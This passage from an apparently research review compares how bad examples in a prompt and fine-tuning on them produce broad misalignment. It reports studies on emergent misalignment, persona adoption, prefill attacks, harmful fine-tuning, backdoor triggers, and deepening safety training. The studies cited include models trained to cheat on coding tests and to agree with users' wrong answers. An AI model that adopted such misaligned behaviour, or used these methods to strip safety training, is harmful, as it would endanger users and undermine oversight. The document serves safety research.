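Training can make repeated passes over the same examples, which has no real equivalent in a prompt. Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned for 50 passes and found that the best result came after a median of 7.5 passes in Llama-2 models and 37 in Llama-3 models. Repeating the examples in the prompt made performance worse. They therefore compared each method at its own best setting. An experimenter studying misalignment could do the same, but should choose the setting by how well the model has learned the narrow task. Choosing the setting with the most broad misalignment would bias the experiment's measurement of broad misalignment.

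Prompting and training also use different parts of each example. Like many experimenters, Zhang and colleagues computed the training loss only on the assistant's answers, so the model never learned to write the user's messages. A prompted model can use the user's messages as evidence too. If those messages suggest that the speakers have bad intentions, the prompt may convey this more directly than training on the answers does. Training on every token would not solve the problem, because the model would also learn to imitate users.

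A model's context window can limit the prompt to far fewer examples than training can use. Ghosh and colleagues trained on up to 1,024 examples, but used at most 32 to compare in-context learning across their 18 models, because that was the most that every model could hold. An experimenter can shrink the training set to fit the window, but a small set may not produce broad misalignment through either prompting or training.

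The hardest difference to remove is that the prompted model still has the examples in its context when it answers. Ghosh and colleagues compare in-context learning to an open-book exam and fine-tuning to a closed-book one. The prompted model also gets the test question after a long conversation, and that length could affect its answer whatever the conversation contains. To reduce this second difference, the experimenter can put an equally long set of harmless examples before the trained model's question.

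That fix has a drawback, because fine-tuning can change how a model uses its prompt. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) found that models fine-tuned on translation in the ordinary way made worse use of a closely related example in the prompt than the same models did before fine-tuning. Harmless examples might therefore restrain a trained model less than they would restrain the original. The finding also complicates the test for a pure change of prior, in which the curves before and after training should be parallel. A general weakening of in-context learning from fine-tuning could also keep them from being parallel.

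### Three ways to match the dose

The simplest way is to use the same number of distinct examples in the prompt and in training. But the result can depend heavily on that number, because models learn at different rates from the two methods. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave the opposites of words with 0% accuracy when its prompt had no examples and 83.2% when it had four. Another 28 examples added only about 12 points. If fine-tuning starts slowly and keeps improving, prompting will give higher accuracy with four examples but may give lower accuracy with 400.

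Another approach is to match fit, meaning how well the model has learned the narrow lesson. The experimenter would compare a prompt and a training run that reach the same loss on held-out items from the same domain, such as new questions about risky investments. Results from Zhang and colleagues give some support for this approach. In most of their training runs, broad misalignment rose steadily as the loss on the narrow task fell, and no learning-rate schedule they tried gave much less misalignment at a similar loss.

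Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal learning, however. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a loss computed with changed weights and one computed after a long prompt aren't directly comparable. Examples can lower the loss on wrong answers as well as right ones, for instance by showing which symbols to expect. They propose a test of discrimination instead. In their experiments with artificial languages, they measured how reliably a model gave a lower loss to grammatical strings than to strings with one error:

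$$\text{AUC} = P\big(\text{loss}(\text{grammatical}) < \text{loss}(\text{ungrammatical})\big).$$

An AUC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. For bad advice, a similar test would measure how often the model gives a higher probability to a bad answer than to a good answer of the same length, on held-out questions from the training domain.

Even a better measure of how well a model fits the examples wouldn't show how broadly it generalizes from them. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model can learn the bad behaviour without becoming broadly misaligned if its training includes a KL penalty, although the broadly misaligned solution reaches a lower loss. So the relation between fit and breadth in ordinary fine-tuning need not hold when a model learns in a very different way, such as from a prompt.

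The most informative option is to vary the number of examples and compare whole dose-response curves. *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021) summarises the difference between two such curves as a number of examples. It compared fine-tuning with and without a written description of the task, measured how many more examples one needed to reach the same accuracy as the other, and averaged this difference over the range of accuracies that both reached. On a large test of logical inference, the description was worth about 3,500 examples. The same calculation can compare a prompt with a training run.

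These invented figures show how the three methods can give different results. Fit is the share of held-out narrow-domain questions on which the model prefers the bad answer.

| Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Fit to the narrow domain | Examples needed in the prompt | Examples needed in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 4 | 32 |
| 10% | 60% | 16 | 64 |
| 15% | 75% | 128 | 96 |
| 30% | 95% | Not reached | 128 |

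Matched by number at 128 examples, training gives 30% misaligned answers and the prompt 15%, a gap of 15 points in favour of training. Matched by fit, there is no gap at all: whenever the two routes fit the narrow domain equally well, they produce the same broad misalignment. On the curves, the prompt needs 28 fewer examples to reach 5%, 48 fewer to reach 10% and 32 more to reach 15%. With straight lines between those points, the average advantage is

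$$\frac{5\times\frac{28+48}{2}+5\times\frac{48-32}{2}}{10}=23 \text{ examples in favour of the prompt.}$$

All three results are correct because each answers a different question. Matching by number shows what a given set of examples does by each route. Matching by fit shows whether the lesson spreads further by one route once the model has learned it equally well by both. But the route affects fit, so matching on fit removes any advantage that training has in teaching the lesson. In this example, the results count against the unequal-dose explanation if dose was defined as the number of examples, but support it if dose was defined as fit. The curves also show that the prompt has a stronger effect at low doses and training at high ones, which an average of 23 examples hides. Experimenters should therefore publish the full curves.

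### The baseline on tasks unrelated to safety

Several controlled studies compare prompting and fine-tuning on harmless material, which bears on the null hypothesis. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues taught Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, so that it could not rely on its pretraining. One dataset had 3,600 one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities. The largest structured dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short documents, with nonsense words for the nouns, verbs and adjectives. They either fine-tuned the model for 200 to 1,000 steps or put the dataset in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to each of several possible answers.

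On the celebrity data, the model had to name a person from a description after seeing the facts only in the opposite order. It was almost always right when the facts were in its prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning on them. The fine-tuned model did worse than the model before fine-tuning because it preferred names it had seen as targets in training. The prompt's advantage was smaller on the structured dataset, where the fine-tuned model got some reversals right, perhaps because other facts in the documents supported them. Neither method did well on categories about which the model had seen only one fact.

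Lampinen and colleagues did not match the prompt to the training data exactly. With the largest datasets, they gave the prompted model only an eighth of the documents, partly because long contexts caused interference. Having fewer documents would normally put the prompted model at a disadvantage, so its better results are harder to dismiss. But the prompt's advantage depended on the model and the number of examples. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the data in its prompt than after fine-tuning. When the task was to apply an invented procedure resembling differentiation, prompting generally worked better with few examples, but its results hardly changed as examples were added, while fine-tuning kept improving.

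Confavreux, Singh and colleagues matched the prompt and training examples more closely in *Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models*. They gave Llama-3-8B pairs of whole numbers below 100, with each pair labelled "Baz" or "Rud" according to which side of a straight line it fell on. The prompt and the fine-tuning used the same pairs in the same order, up to 200 per label, and they fine-tuned the original model afresh for each number of examples. They tested both methods on all 10,000 possible pairs. Accuracy was similar with both methods and improved at a similar speed.

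The errors were different, however. The prompted model tended to repeat a label for any pair that shared a number with an example, and it leaned towards a simpler rule based on which number is larger. The fine-tuned model leaned less towards that rule and was more confident. When the examples strictly alternated between the two labels, the prompted model ignored the numbers and gave every new pair the same label. These results come from simple classification tasks, but they show a weakness in matching by fit. A prompted model and a fine-tuned model can be equally accurate on held-out items and still have learned different rules, which would make them behave differently elsewhere.

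Ghosh and colleagues found a different pattern with artificial grammars. In most models, fine-tuning beat prompting on new strings from the language the models had learned. On languages with altered grammar rules, the two methods did about equally well, and both succeeded only when the change was small. As the number of examples grew, the two methods' losses on the same strings became less correlated. All the models were pretrained without instruction tuning, so safety training could not have caused these results.

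Prompts did better on reversed facts, fine-tuning did better on grammar, and neither was clearly ahead in accuracy on the number task. The two routes evidently generalise differently even without safety training or harmful content, but the direction of the difference depends on the task, the model and the dose. No single baseline can be subtracted from every susceptibility gap. Experimenters need to measure one for their own model, with a harmless trait taught by both routes at the same doses. If $G_{\text{bad}}$ is the gap for bad examples and $G_{\text{harmless}}$ the gap for the harmless trait, both in log-odds, then

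$$E = G_{\text{bad}} - G_{\text{harmless}}$$

is the part that ordinary differences between prompting and training leave unexplained. $E$ is still only as good as the choice of trait. A habit such as mentioning goblins may be easier to teach than bad advice for reasons unrelated to safety, so several harmless traits would give a more reliable baseline than one.

### The prompt in place at test time

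The bad examples are always present when the prompt arm is tested, but in the training arm the experimenter decides what surrounds the question, and this choice can greatly change the measured effect. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied when a trained behaviour appears only under the system prompt used in training. They fine-tuned two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users' wrong solutions, and cheating on coding tests. They trained each model on each behaviour with 15 system prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models.

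They then tested each model under its own training prompt and under others. Let $B(s';s)$ be the rate of the behaviour under test prompt $s'$ after training under prompt $s$, and let $S$ be the other test prompts, leaving out any that directly ask for the behaviour. The narrowness of what the model learned is

$$\Delta(s)=B(s;s)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s'\in S}B(s';s).$$

A large value means that the behaviour mostly stays with its training prompt. They propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training under a prompt that evokes this persona would change behaviour everywhere, while training under a prompt that evokes a very different character would have a more local effect. To test this, they compared the activations that each system prompt produced with those from the model's default prompt. The further apart these activations were before training,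 the more the trained behaviour tended to stay with its training prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

They also intervened by training a model under a "Playful Mentor" prompt to answer ordinary web text as it would by default, before teaching it the behaviours under that prompt. Narrowness fell from 18.5 points to −0.1 for cheating and from 26.0 to 5.6 for agreeing with users, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. This is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism than it appears, because a control that barely changed the distance from the default persona still lowered the narrowness of agreeing with users to 16.9. Extra training of any kind may therefore account for some of the effect.

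The prompt used to test a trained model can change the sign of the measured susceptibility gap. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", with an added penalty for changing its answers under the default prompt. The model mentioned goblins in 61.0% of answers under the training prompt and in 4.5% under the others. Suppose examples in the prompt had produced a rate of 20%. The susceptibility gap would be +41 points if the trained model were tested under its training prompt, and −15.5 points under the others. The second result would look like resistance to training, although the model had learned the behaviour.

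A matched comparison therefore needs to test both arms under the same system prompts, including the one used in training. The experimenter should report each result separately, because an average would hide whether the trained behaviour is weak everywhere or strong in one place. Each system prompt should also be tested with different conversations before the question. Zhao and colleagues varied only system prompts and left open whether their findings extend to contexts built up over several turns, which is the kind of context that in-context examples create. A trained model might behave well when a question comes alone and badly when it follows a conversation resembling the training data.

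## What the same bad examples do in a prompt and in training

The best-known evidence for a susceptibility gap comes from an unmatched comparison. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers, after which about 20% of its answers to eight questions unrelated to code were misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 256 such examples in GPT-4o's prompt had no such effect. Later experiments with other examples and models have shown that prompts, like training, can change a model's character, but they haven't explained why the two results for GPT-4o differed.

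### Why insecure code was a poor test

The contrast was smaller than those figures suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* points out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions afterwards for their interesting answers. The rate on the 48 questions they had registered in advance was only 6%. The training run also used 23 times as many examples as the longest prompt.

Afonin and colleagues repeated the prompt half of the comparison with 64 insecure-code examples in two Gemini 2.5 models and two Qwen3 models. None of the four gave a misaligned answer, although 64 examples of bad advice produced misaligned answers at rates as high as 17%. They suspect that the format explains the difference. With its prompt full of code, Qwen3 Max responded to a remark about a hangover with the opening lines of a web server program. The judge labels such replies as code and gives them no alignment score,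 so they can't count as misaligned even if the model has become misaligned.

Insecure code is also a relatively weak cause of misalignment in training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that GPT-4o became more misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of bad advice than after training on insecure code, though it attributes this to how the advice was generated, not to code itself. The medical advice that Li and colleagues rewrote as computer functions could help separate the effects of content and format. If the original advice misaligned a prompted model and the rewritten version did not, format would be a likely reason for the null result with GPT-4o.

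### Bad advice in the prompt

For their main experiment, Afonin and colleagues put 16 examples before open-ended questions, all from one narrow dataset of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. A single user message contained the examples as plain-text pairs of prompts and responses, and ended with an empty response for the model to fill in. The questions were Betley and colleagues' 48 preregistered questions, minus any on the same subject as the examples. GPT-4o judged the answers using the usual thresholds for alignment and coherence.

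Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned answers 21.4% of the time. The other three Gemini models ranged from 9.9% to 12.5%, and two Grok models were both at 6.4%. Rates were much lower in Kimi K2 (0.5% and 1.6% in two versions) and Qwen3 Max (1.1%), and two smaller Qwen3 models gave no misaligned answers. When Afonin and colleagues asked the same questions without any examples as a control, the judge flagged only one answer across all the models, in which Gemini 3 Pro gave unfriendly but legal advice about keeping a neighbour off a lawn.

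The examples didn't have to be harmful. Afonin and colleagues also used common misconceptions, such as the belief that red angers bulls, after removing any that could be dangerous. Eight of nine models gave some misaligned answers. With 16 examples, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate, 24.2%, and two were enough to produce some misalignment in that model. Its rate fell to 7.9% when a quarter of the 16 statements were true, and to 1.6% when half were. The effect of bad examples in a prompt therefore depends on what else the prompt contains as well as on their number.

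Larger models did not resist bad examples better than smaller ones. Afonin and colleagues made nine comparisons between a larger and a smaller model of the same family, and counted a difference only if the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The larger model was more misaligned in five comparisons and less misaligned in one, and the intervals overlapped in the other three. This is fairly weak evidence that size increases susceptibility, because three of the five comparisons are between Qwen3 Max, with a misalignment rate of about 1%, and a smaller Qwen model with a rate of zero. Google and xAI also don't publish the sizes of their models, so the comparisons for those two companies assume that the more expensive model is larger.

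Other results suggest that susceptibility depends more on the model family than on size. Liu and colleagues found no misaligned answers from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5 with eight examples in the prompt. They collected only 32 answers per condition, so a true rate of 9% would still have had a 5% chance of producing none. Their result for Qwen2.5-72B is firmer because the model gave no misaligned answers with 8, 64 or 128 examples.

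The two studies found different effects from adding more bad examples. Afonin and colleagues found that misalignment rose in two models as the number of misconceptions increased from 2 to 32. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro examples of risky financial advice, and its misalignment rate was about 40% with two to eight examples, 27.4% with 16 and 7.8% with 64, as the model refused more often. They used a single set of examples, so the fall could be due to which examples came later or to the length of the prompt. If adding examples does lower the rate, an experimenter who lengthens the prompt to match a training set could widen the gap between prompting and training instead of closing it.

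### Telling the model what to put first

The models' written reasoning often seemed to identify their advice as bad. Afonin and colleagues examined 264 reasoning traces, and 67% of those behind misaligned answers contained words such as "harm", "dangerous" or "reckless". In some, the model described a choice between continuing the pattern of wrong answers and protecting the user. Afonin and colleagues therefore proposed that misalignment from bad examples in a prompt comes from a conflict between giving safe answers and following the context, both of which training rewards. If so, telling the model which to put first should change the result. To test this, they added one short instruction to prompts containing 16 misconceptions.

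| Model | No instruction | Put safety first | Put context first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.2% | 1.2% | 41.2% |
| Grok 4 | 7.7% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.8% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 3.4% | 0% | 15.1% |

Three of the four models moved in both predicted directions. Grok 4 did not get worse when told to follow the context. The conflict hypothesis can explain this only if Grok was already following the context as much as it would.

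The test confirms that a prompted model can still give a safe answer and that one sentence can change whether it does. It is weaker evidence that a conflict caused the misalignment, because any model that follows instructions would tend to respond this way. Liu and colleagues ran into the same problem when they told Gemini to continue the pattern in eight harmful documents. Misalignment on unrelated questions rose from 0% to 54.3%, while the same instruction with safe documents of equal length had no effect. They acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following predicts both results.

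The test also provides no evidence about changes to weights, because every model kept its original weights. Afonin and colleagues did not give the instructions to a fine-tuned model, though that would be an easy experiment to add. If "put safety first" restored a model misaligned by training as readily as it restores a prompted one, training and prompting would probably both be changing which of two available behaviours the model produces. If the instruction failed, training must have done something that a prompt can't easily reverse, although that could still be a much larger shift between the same two behaviours.

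### The same facts by both routes

Berczi and colleagues came closest to a matched comparison, using harmless material. They studied weird generalisation, in which narrow and often innocuous examples change a model's behaviour broadly. Their examples were up to 90 facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his favourite music, none of which named him. They asked each test question 20 times in separate conversations and measured whether the model identified itself as Hitler and how well aligned its other answers were.

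In Llama 3.3 70B, which took on the persona after about six facts, the average alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100 on five main questions. It fell less, from about 91 to 74, on a wider set of 38 questions, many of which had little to do with Hitler's beliefs. Berczi and colleagues infer from the failure of the prompts about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names that a prompt needs to point to a coherent character familiar from pretraining. But if fine-tuning the same model on those datasets changes its behaviour broadly, training can produce a change that 90 examples in a prompt cannot. A theory in which prompts and training both merely add evidence for a familiar character would then have to explain the difference.

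With the Hitler facts in its prompt, GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler up to about 90% of the time. When fine-tuned on 90 such facts, it did so 71% of the time after two passes and 99% after five. The gap on this question was therefore about −19 points after two passes and +9 after five. This is evidence that the gap can be negative and that its sign can depend on when training stops. However, the question tests claimed identity, not harmful behaviour.

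Berczi and colleagues then tried to reverse the training with contrary facts in the prompt, such as answers in which the model says it is an AI and has no body. These recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes of training, but only 14% after five. Training could have made the persona harder to remove just by changing the model's prior. On the log-odds scale that Bigelow and colleagues use, 71% is 0.9 and 99% is 4.6. If the contrary facts subtracted 3 from each, 71% would fall to 11%, but 99% would fall only to 83%.

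Another result is harder to explain with a single prior. Berczi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona only when special tags surrounded the text. Contrary facts inside the tags cut the persona's frequency from 60% to zero, but the same kind of facts without the tags raised it to 72%. The model evidently had separate priors for tagged and untagged text, so adding one number to the log-odds for every prompt can't describe what training did.

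Prompting and training may also differ in ways that the rates don't measure. Berczi and colleagues think that prompted personas are largely role play, in which a model infers that the user wants it to act as someone. Their early experiments suggest that personas from training are less like role play. If so, a prompted model and a trained model with equal rates could behave differently once a user gives them a reason to drop the character.

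### How much training it takes

The number of examples is a poor measure of dose in training too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* compared 12 open models trained on 5,400 examples of insecure code with copies trained on secure code. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and a judge scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B scored significantly worse than their secure-code copies in both training runs, which used different random seeds. Three other models did so in one run.

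The timing matters more for the comparison with prompts. After eight training steps of 128 examples each, or about 1,000 examples, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task without becoming measurably more misaligned than the copy trained on secure code. By the end of training, its alignment score was 3.1 points lower than the copy's in one run and 4.4 lower in the other. It may already have been slightly more misaligned at step eight, but any difference was not significant and was much smaller than at the end.

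At that batch size, training on 256 examples would take two steps. GPT-4o might therefore have stayed well behaved after training on 256 examples of insecure code, as it did with 256 in its prompt. Without a control that trains on 256 examples, the original contrast may reflect only the number of examples, which was 256 in the prompt and 6,000 in training.

The same 6,000 examples can produce different amounts of misalignment depending on how the model is trained. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B for a single pass on the insecure code of Betley and colleagues. Low-rank adapters gave a misalignment rate of 3.4%, while full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, gave 0.3%. The two methods also used different learning rates, which alone can have a large effect. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cutting GPT-4o's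 learning rate to 3% of the default preserved 97.7% of its performance on the coding task but removed 76.5% of the misalignment. If an experiment matches only the number of examples, the choice of training method can therefore make the susceptibility gap large or small.

These results also seem to count against matching by fit, since DeepSeek-V3.1 had nearly mastered the task both before and after it became misaligned. But in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found that across Qwen and Llama models, the relationship between behaviour inside and outside the training domain stayed roughly the same when they changed the learning rate or the length of training. This agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found when they varied the learning schedule.

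The choice of scale may explain part of the disagreement. Mukherjee and colleagues measured rates in probits, which convert a percentage into a distance along a bell curve. A rate of 50% is 0 probits, 93% is about 1.5 and 99.9% is about 3.1. Suppose a model writes insecure code 93% of the time at one checkpoint and 99.9% at a later one. In percentage points it has almost finished learning by the first checkpoint, but in probits it is only about halfway from 50% to 99.9%. Misalignment that seems to appear late in percentage points could therefore be following the task quite closely in probits.

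The training domain also matters. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, all 12 models trained on bad medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning 38.6% of the task. The misalignment benchmark includes questions about safety and harm, which overlap with medical advice, so some of the early misalignment may just be the trained behaviour. Mukherjee and colleagues found that training only the later layers reduced unsafe behaviour outside the domain while preserving most of the learning inside it. Experimenters comparing a training run with a prompt would therefore have to control which layers are trained, as well as how well the model fits the examples.

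### Which comparisons are missing

Existing studies fill only some of the cells of a matched-data comparison at several doses.

| Model and examples | Result in the prompt | Result in training | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code | No misalignment with up to 256 examples | About 20% after 6,000 examples | Training on 256 examples or fewer |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, risky financial advice | 0% with 8 examples | Misaligned | Equal doses and a shared test |
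| Gemini 3.1 Pro, risky financial advice | 30.6% with 8 examples | Empty | Any training run |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, insecure code | Empty | Misaligned late in training | Any prompt |
| Qwen2.5-32B, insecure code | Empty | 0.3% or 3.4%, depending on the method | Any prompt |
| GPT-4.1, facts about Hitler | Persona up to about 90% of the time | 71% after two passes, 99% after five | Harmful examples |

The second row combines prompts from Liu and colleagues with a training result from Rao and colleagues. It is the best sign of a positive gap on bad advice, but eight examples in a prompt are far fewer than a normal training set contains. This row would also be the easiest to complete, since anyone can download the model. An experimenter could train the model on 8, 64 and 128 examples from the financial dataset and put the same examples in its prompt.

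Li and colleagues tested both prompting and training on the same four models, but used different examples for each. On a 100-point scale for evil, the models' answers averaged 27.7 after training on insecure code and 17.5 with eight evil answers in the prompt. They averaged 49.9 with a system prompt that told the models to be evil. A prompt can evidently change these models' answers more than that training did, so a general limit on prompting can't explain why the eight examples had a smaller effect.

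Comparing results across rows is risky because the models that respond most to prompts are mostly not the ones researchers have trained. The same model can also look resistant or susceptible depending on the material. Llama 3.3 70B readily adopted Hitler's persona from a prompt, but in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, training it on insecure code did not make it significantly more misaligned than training it on secure code in either run.

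### How the explanations fare

The unequal-dose explanation doesn't hold in its simplest form, in which the number of examples accounts for the gap. The same number can have very different effects in training, and more examples in a prompt may even reduce misalignment. The explanation is still possible if dose means how well the model has learned the narrow lesson, and the line that Mukherjee and colleagues found gives this version some support. This version could explain the GPT-4o contrast if training on 256 examples turned out to have no effect.

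The experiment with tags makes a change of prior that is the same for every prompt seem less likely. The broader claim that prompts and training produce different updates could still be true, and so could the claim that they add different amounts of the same evidence. Berczi and colleagues favour an explanation based on a shared belief about which character the model is playing, but their results on rates alone can't distinguish between these views. The null hypothesis already had some support from the GPT-4o version without safety training. It now has a little more, because prompting and training gave different results for facts that were individually harmless.

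These experiments don't distinguish between shallow safety, prompt-only coverage and masking, because none of them varied a model's safety training and then tested bad examples both in prompts and in training. The results from Gemini and Grok rule out the idea that safety training makes every model resist bad examples in its prompt. Prompt-only coverage could explain these results if developers trained the models on harmful requests but not on harmless questions that follow bad advice, but outsiders usually don't know which prompts a developer used. The reasoning traces are consistent with masking, since the models still recognised danger while giving dangerous answers. They aren't evidence against erasure, though, because a prompt doesn't change the weights, so it can't erase what they store.

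## Changing how many tokens deep safety training reaches

Experimenters can vary a model's safety training by changing its token depth, which is how far into a response the training changes the model's next-token probabilities. Only the shallow-safety explanation clearly predicts that the susceptibility gap shrinks as token depth increases.

The result can support or weaken the explanation only if the new training deepens safety without changing anything else that protects the model, such as the amount of safety data it has seen. The experimenter also has to test both bad examples in the prompt and fine-tuning on them, before and after the change. Qi and colleagues met only some of these conditions when they deepened the safety of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model that Meta released in 2023. Newer models may respond differently.

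### Measuring depth one token at a time

For their token-by-token comparison of safety-trained and pretrained models, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful instructions. For position $k$ in an answer $y$ to a request $x$, they computed

$$D_k = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big).$$

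$D_k$ measures how differently the two models would continue after reading the same request and the same first $k-1$ tokens of the harmful answer. The answer has to be harmful. On a refusal, the models might agree at later tokens just because pretraining already teaches a model how refusals continue. Partway through a harmful answer, a model with deep safety training should still tend to switch to a refusal, while the pretrained model continues the answer. $D_k$ should therefore stay high, but in the Llama and Gemma models it soon fell.

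KL divergence measures the size of a change but not its kind, so a high $D_k$ could reflect something as minor as different punctuation. A behavioural test avoids this problem. The experimenter supplies a prefill, meaning the opening words of a response, and checks whether the model continues harmfully. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave almost no harmful answers without a prefill, but 42.1% were harmful when it was given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer and 57.0% when it was given 40, so most of the increase came from the first 5 tokens.

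A model can therefore look very safe on ordinary tests without being safe one token into a reply. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is the product of two factors,

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1).$$

Suppose safety training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at one. The model then never gives the harmful answer on its own, but always completes it once someone supplies the first token.

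### Teaching a model to turn back

To make safety deeper, Qi and colleagues trained the model to return to a refusal partway through a harmful answer. They used 256 examples, each with a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The objective was

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r)\sim D_H,\;k\sim P_k}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim D_B}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big].$$

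The first expectation is the loss on refusals from the safety dataset $D_H$. The model reads the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and training makes it more likely to continue with the refusal. The harmful tokens are only context, so this loss doesn't train the model to write them. Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise $k$ is a random number from 1 to 100.

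The other expectation is over $D_B$, which pairs harmless instructions $x'$ with the original model's own answers $y'$. Training on these pairs keeps the model useful by limiting changes in how it handles normal requests. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2, which gave the harmless data four times the weight of the safety data.

Training made 10 passes over the 256 examples in batches of 16, or 160 updates. It started from the finished chat model because Meta had not published the data and methods behind the original safety training. Afterwards, $D_k$ was much higher at later tokens of harmful answers. Usefulness barely changed. A judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before this training.

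### Prefills and fine-tuning compared

Qi and colleagues then tested the original and deepened models with prefills and with fine-tuning. One fine-tuning set contained 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Another trained the model to see itself as a completely obedient agent. A third planted a backdoor by pairing harmful requests with harmful answers when a trigger phrase was present and with refusals otherwise.

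| Test | Original model | Deepened model | Relative reduction | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-token prefill | 42.1% | 2.8% | 93% | 25 |
| 40-token prefill | 57.0% | 4.5% | 92% | 28 |
| Training on harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 38% | 6.5 |
| Training on an obedient identity | 79.5% | 53.9% | 32% | 3.3 |
| Backdoor, with the trigger | 90.9% | 80.0% | 12% | 2.5 |

Deepening safety training cut the rate of harmful responses to a 5-token prefill from 42.1% to 2.8%, a 93% reduction. It reduced the rate by 38% after harmful training and by 12% after a triggered backdoor. The three reductions rank in the same order when measured in odds.

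After harmful training, the deepened model still gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests. If shallow safety were the only reason harmful training works, and deepening had fixed it, the training should have been about as ineffective as the prefills were. Shallow safety explains the weakness to short prefills very well, but on this evidence it explains less than half of the weakness to training. Qi and colleagues do not claim that it explains every vulnerability.

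A defender of the shallow-safety explanation could reply that the deeper training was only a partial fix. It taught the model to break off a harmful answer and refuse somewhere in the first hundred tokens. A prefill starts the model partway through a harmful answer but doesn't change that habit. Training on harmful examples works against the habit at every position, because those answers run from beginning to end without breaking off. This reply is plausible, but it changes the theory. Safety would then be fragile because training can easily switch it off at any position where it acts, which is closer to the masking explanation than to a claim about the first few tokens.

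These tests also don't measure the susceptibility gap, because a prefill is part of the model's own reply, whereas in-context induction puts bad examples in the prompt. Deepening lowered the harmful response rate after training by 33.7 points, from 88.9% to 55.2%. The gap in percentage points therefore shrank unless the rate with bad examples in the prompt fell by at least as much, which is impossible if that rate started below 33.7%. The gap in log-odds could still have grown. For example, if the rate with bad examples in the prompt fell from 10% to 1%, its log-odds would drop by 2.4, compared with 1.9 for the rate after training. Running the deepened model with harmful examples in its prompt would show whether the gap shrank, and would take little compute.

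### Extra safety data and gentler training

The deepened model also received more safety training than the original. This training used 256 additional harmful requests, paired half the time with ordinary refusals. A depth-zero control would train the original model on the same requests and refusals, with $k$ always at zero.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues ran this control for prefills in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026). They trained one copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary refusals and another on refusals that followed 50 tokens of a harmful answer. With a 25-token prefill, the copy trained on ordinary refusals gave harmful answers 75.3% of the time, and the other copy did so 3.8% of the time. With a 100-token prefill, the rates were 84.3% and 20.9%. Extra refusals alone evidently give little protection against prefills, so most of the protection comes from the greater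 depth of the training.

That comparison did not involve harmful fine-tuning, so the fall from 88.9% to 55.2% could be partly or wholly due to extra training on refusals. If any of it was, the shallow-safety explanation is weaker, because depth then explains less than 38%.

Learning-rate warmup, in which training begins with very small updates and gradually makes them larger, also complicates the results. When Qi and colleagues trained the original model on Samsum, a harmless dataset of dialogue summaries, its harmful response rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. With warmup over the first 10 updates, the rate rose to only 3.8%. The deepened model reached 2.1% without warmup, so warmup protected the original model nearly as well as deepening did.

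Warmup helps because most of the loss of safety happens in the first steps. In a run of more than 600 updates on Samsum, the harmful response rate had already reached 22.1% after 10 updates. Qi and colleagues suggest that this happens because the chat model gives high probability to opening phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the summaries start straight away. The first tokens of the summaries therefore get low probability and produce large gradients, and the resulting updates may disturb refusals as well. If this is right, shallow safety is a good explanation of why training on harmless data makes models less safe.

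With warmup in both arms, the benefits of deepening look different.

| Training set, with warmup | Original model | Deepened model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 89.4% | 51.5% |
| Obedient identity | 44.8% | 37.0% |
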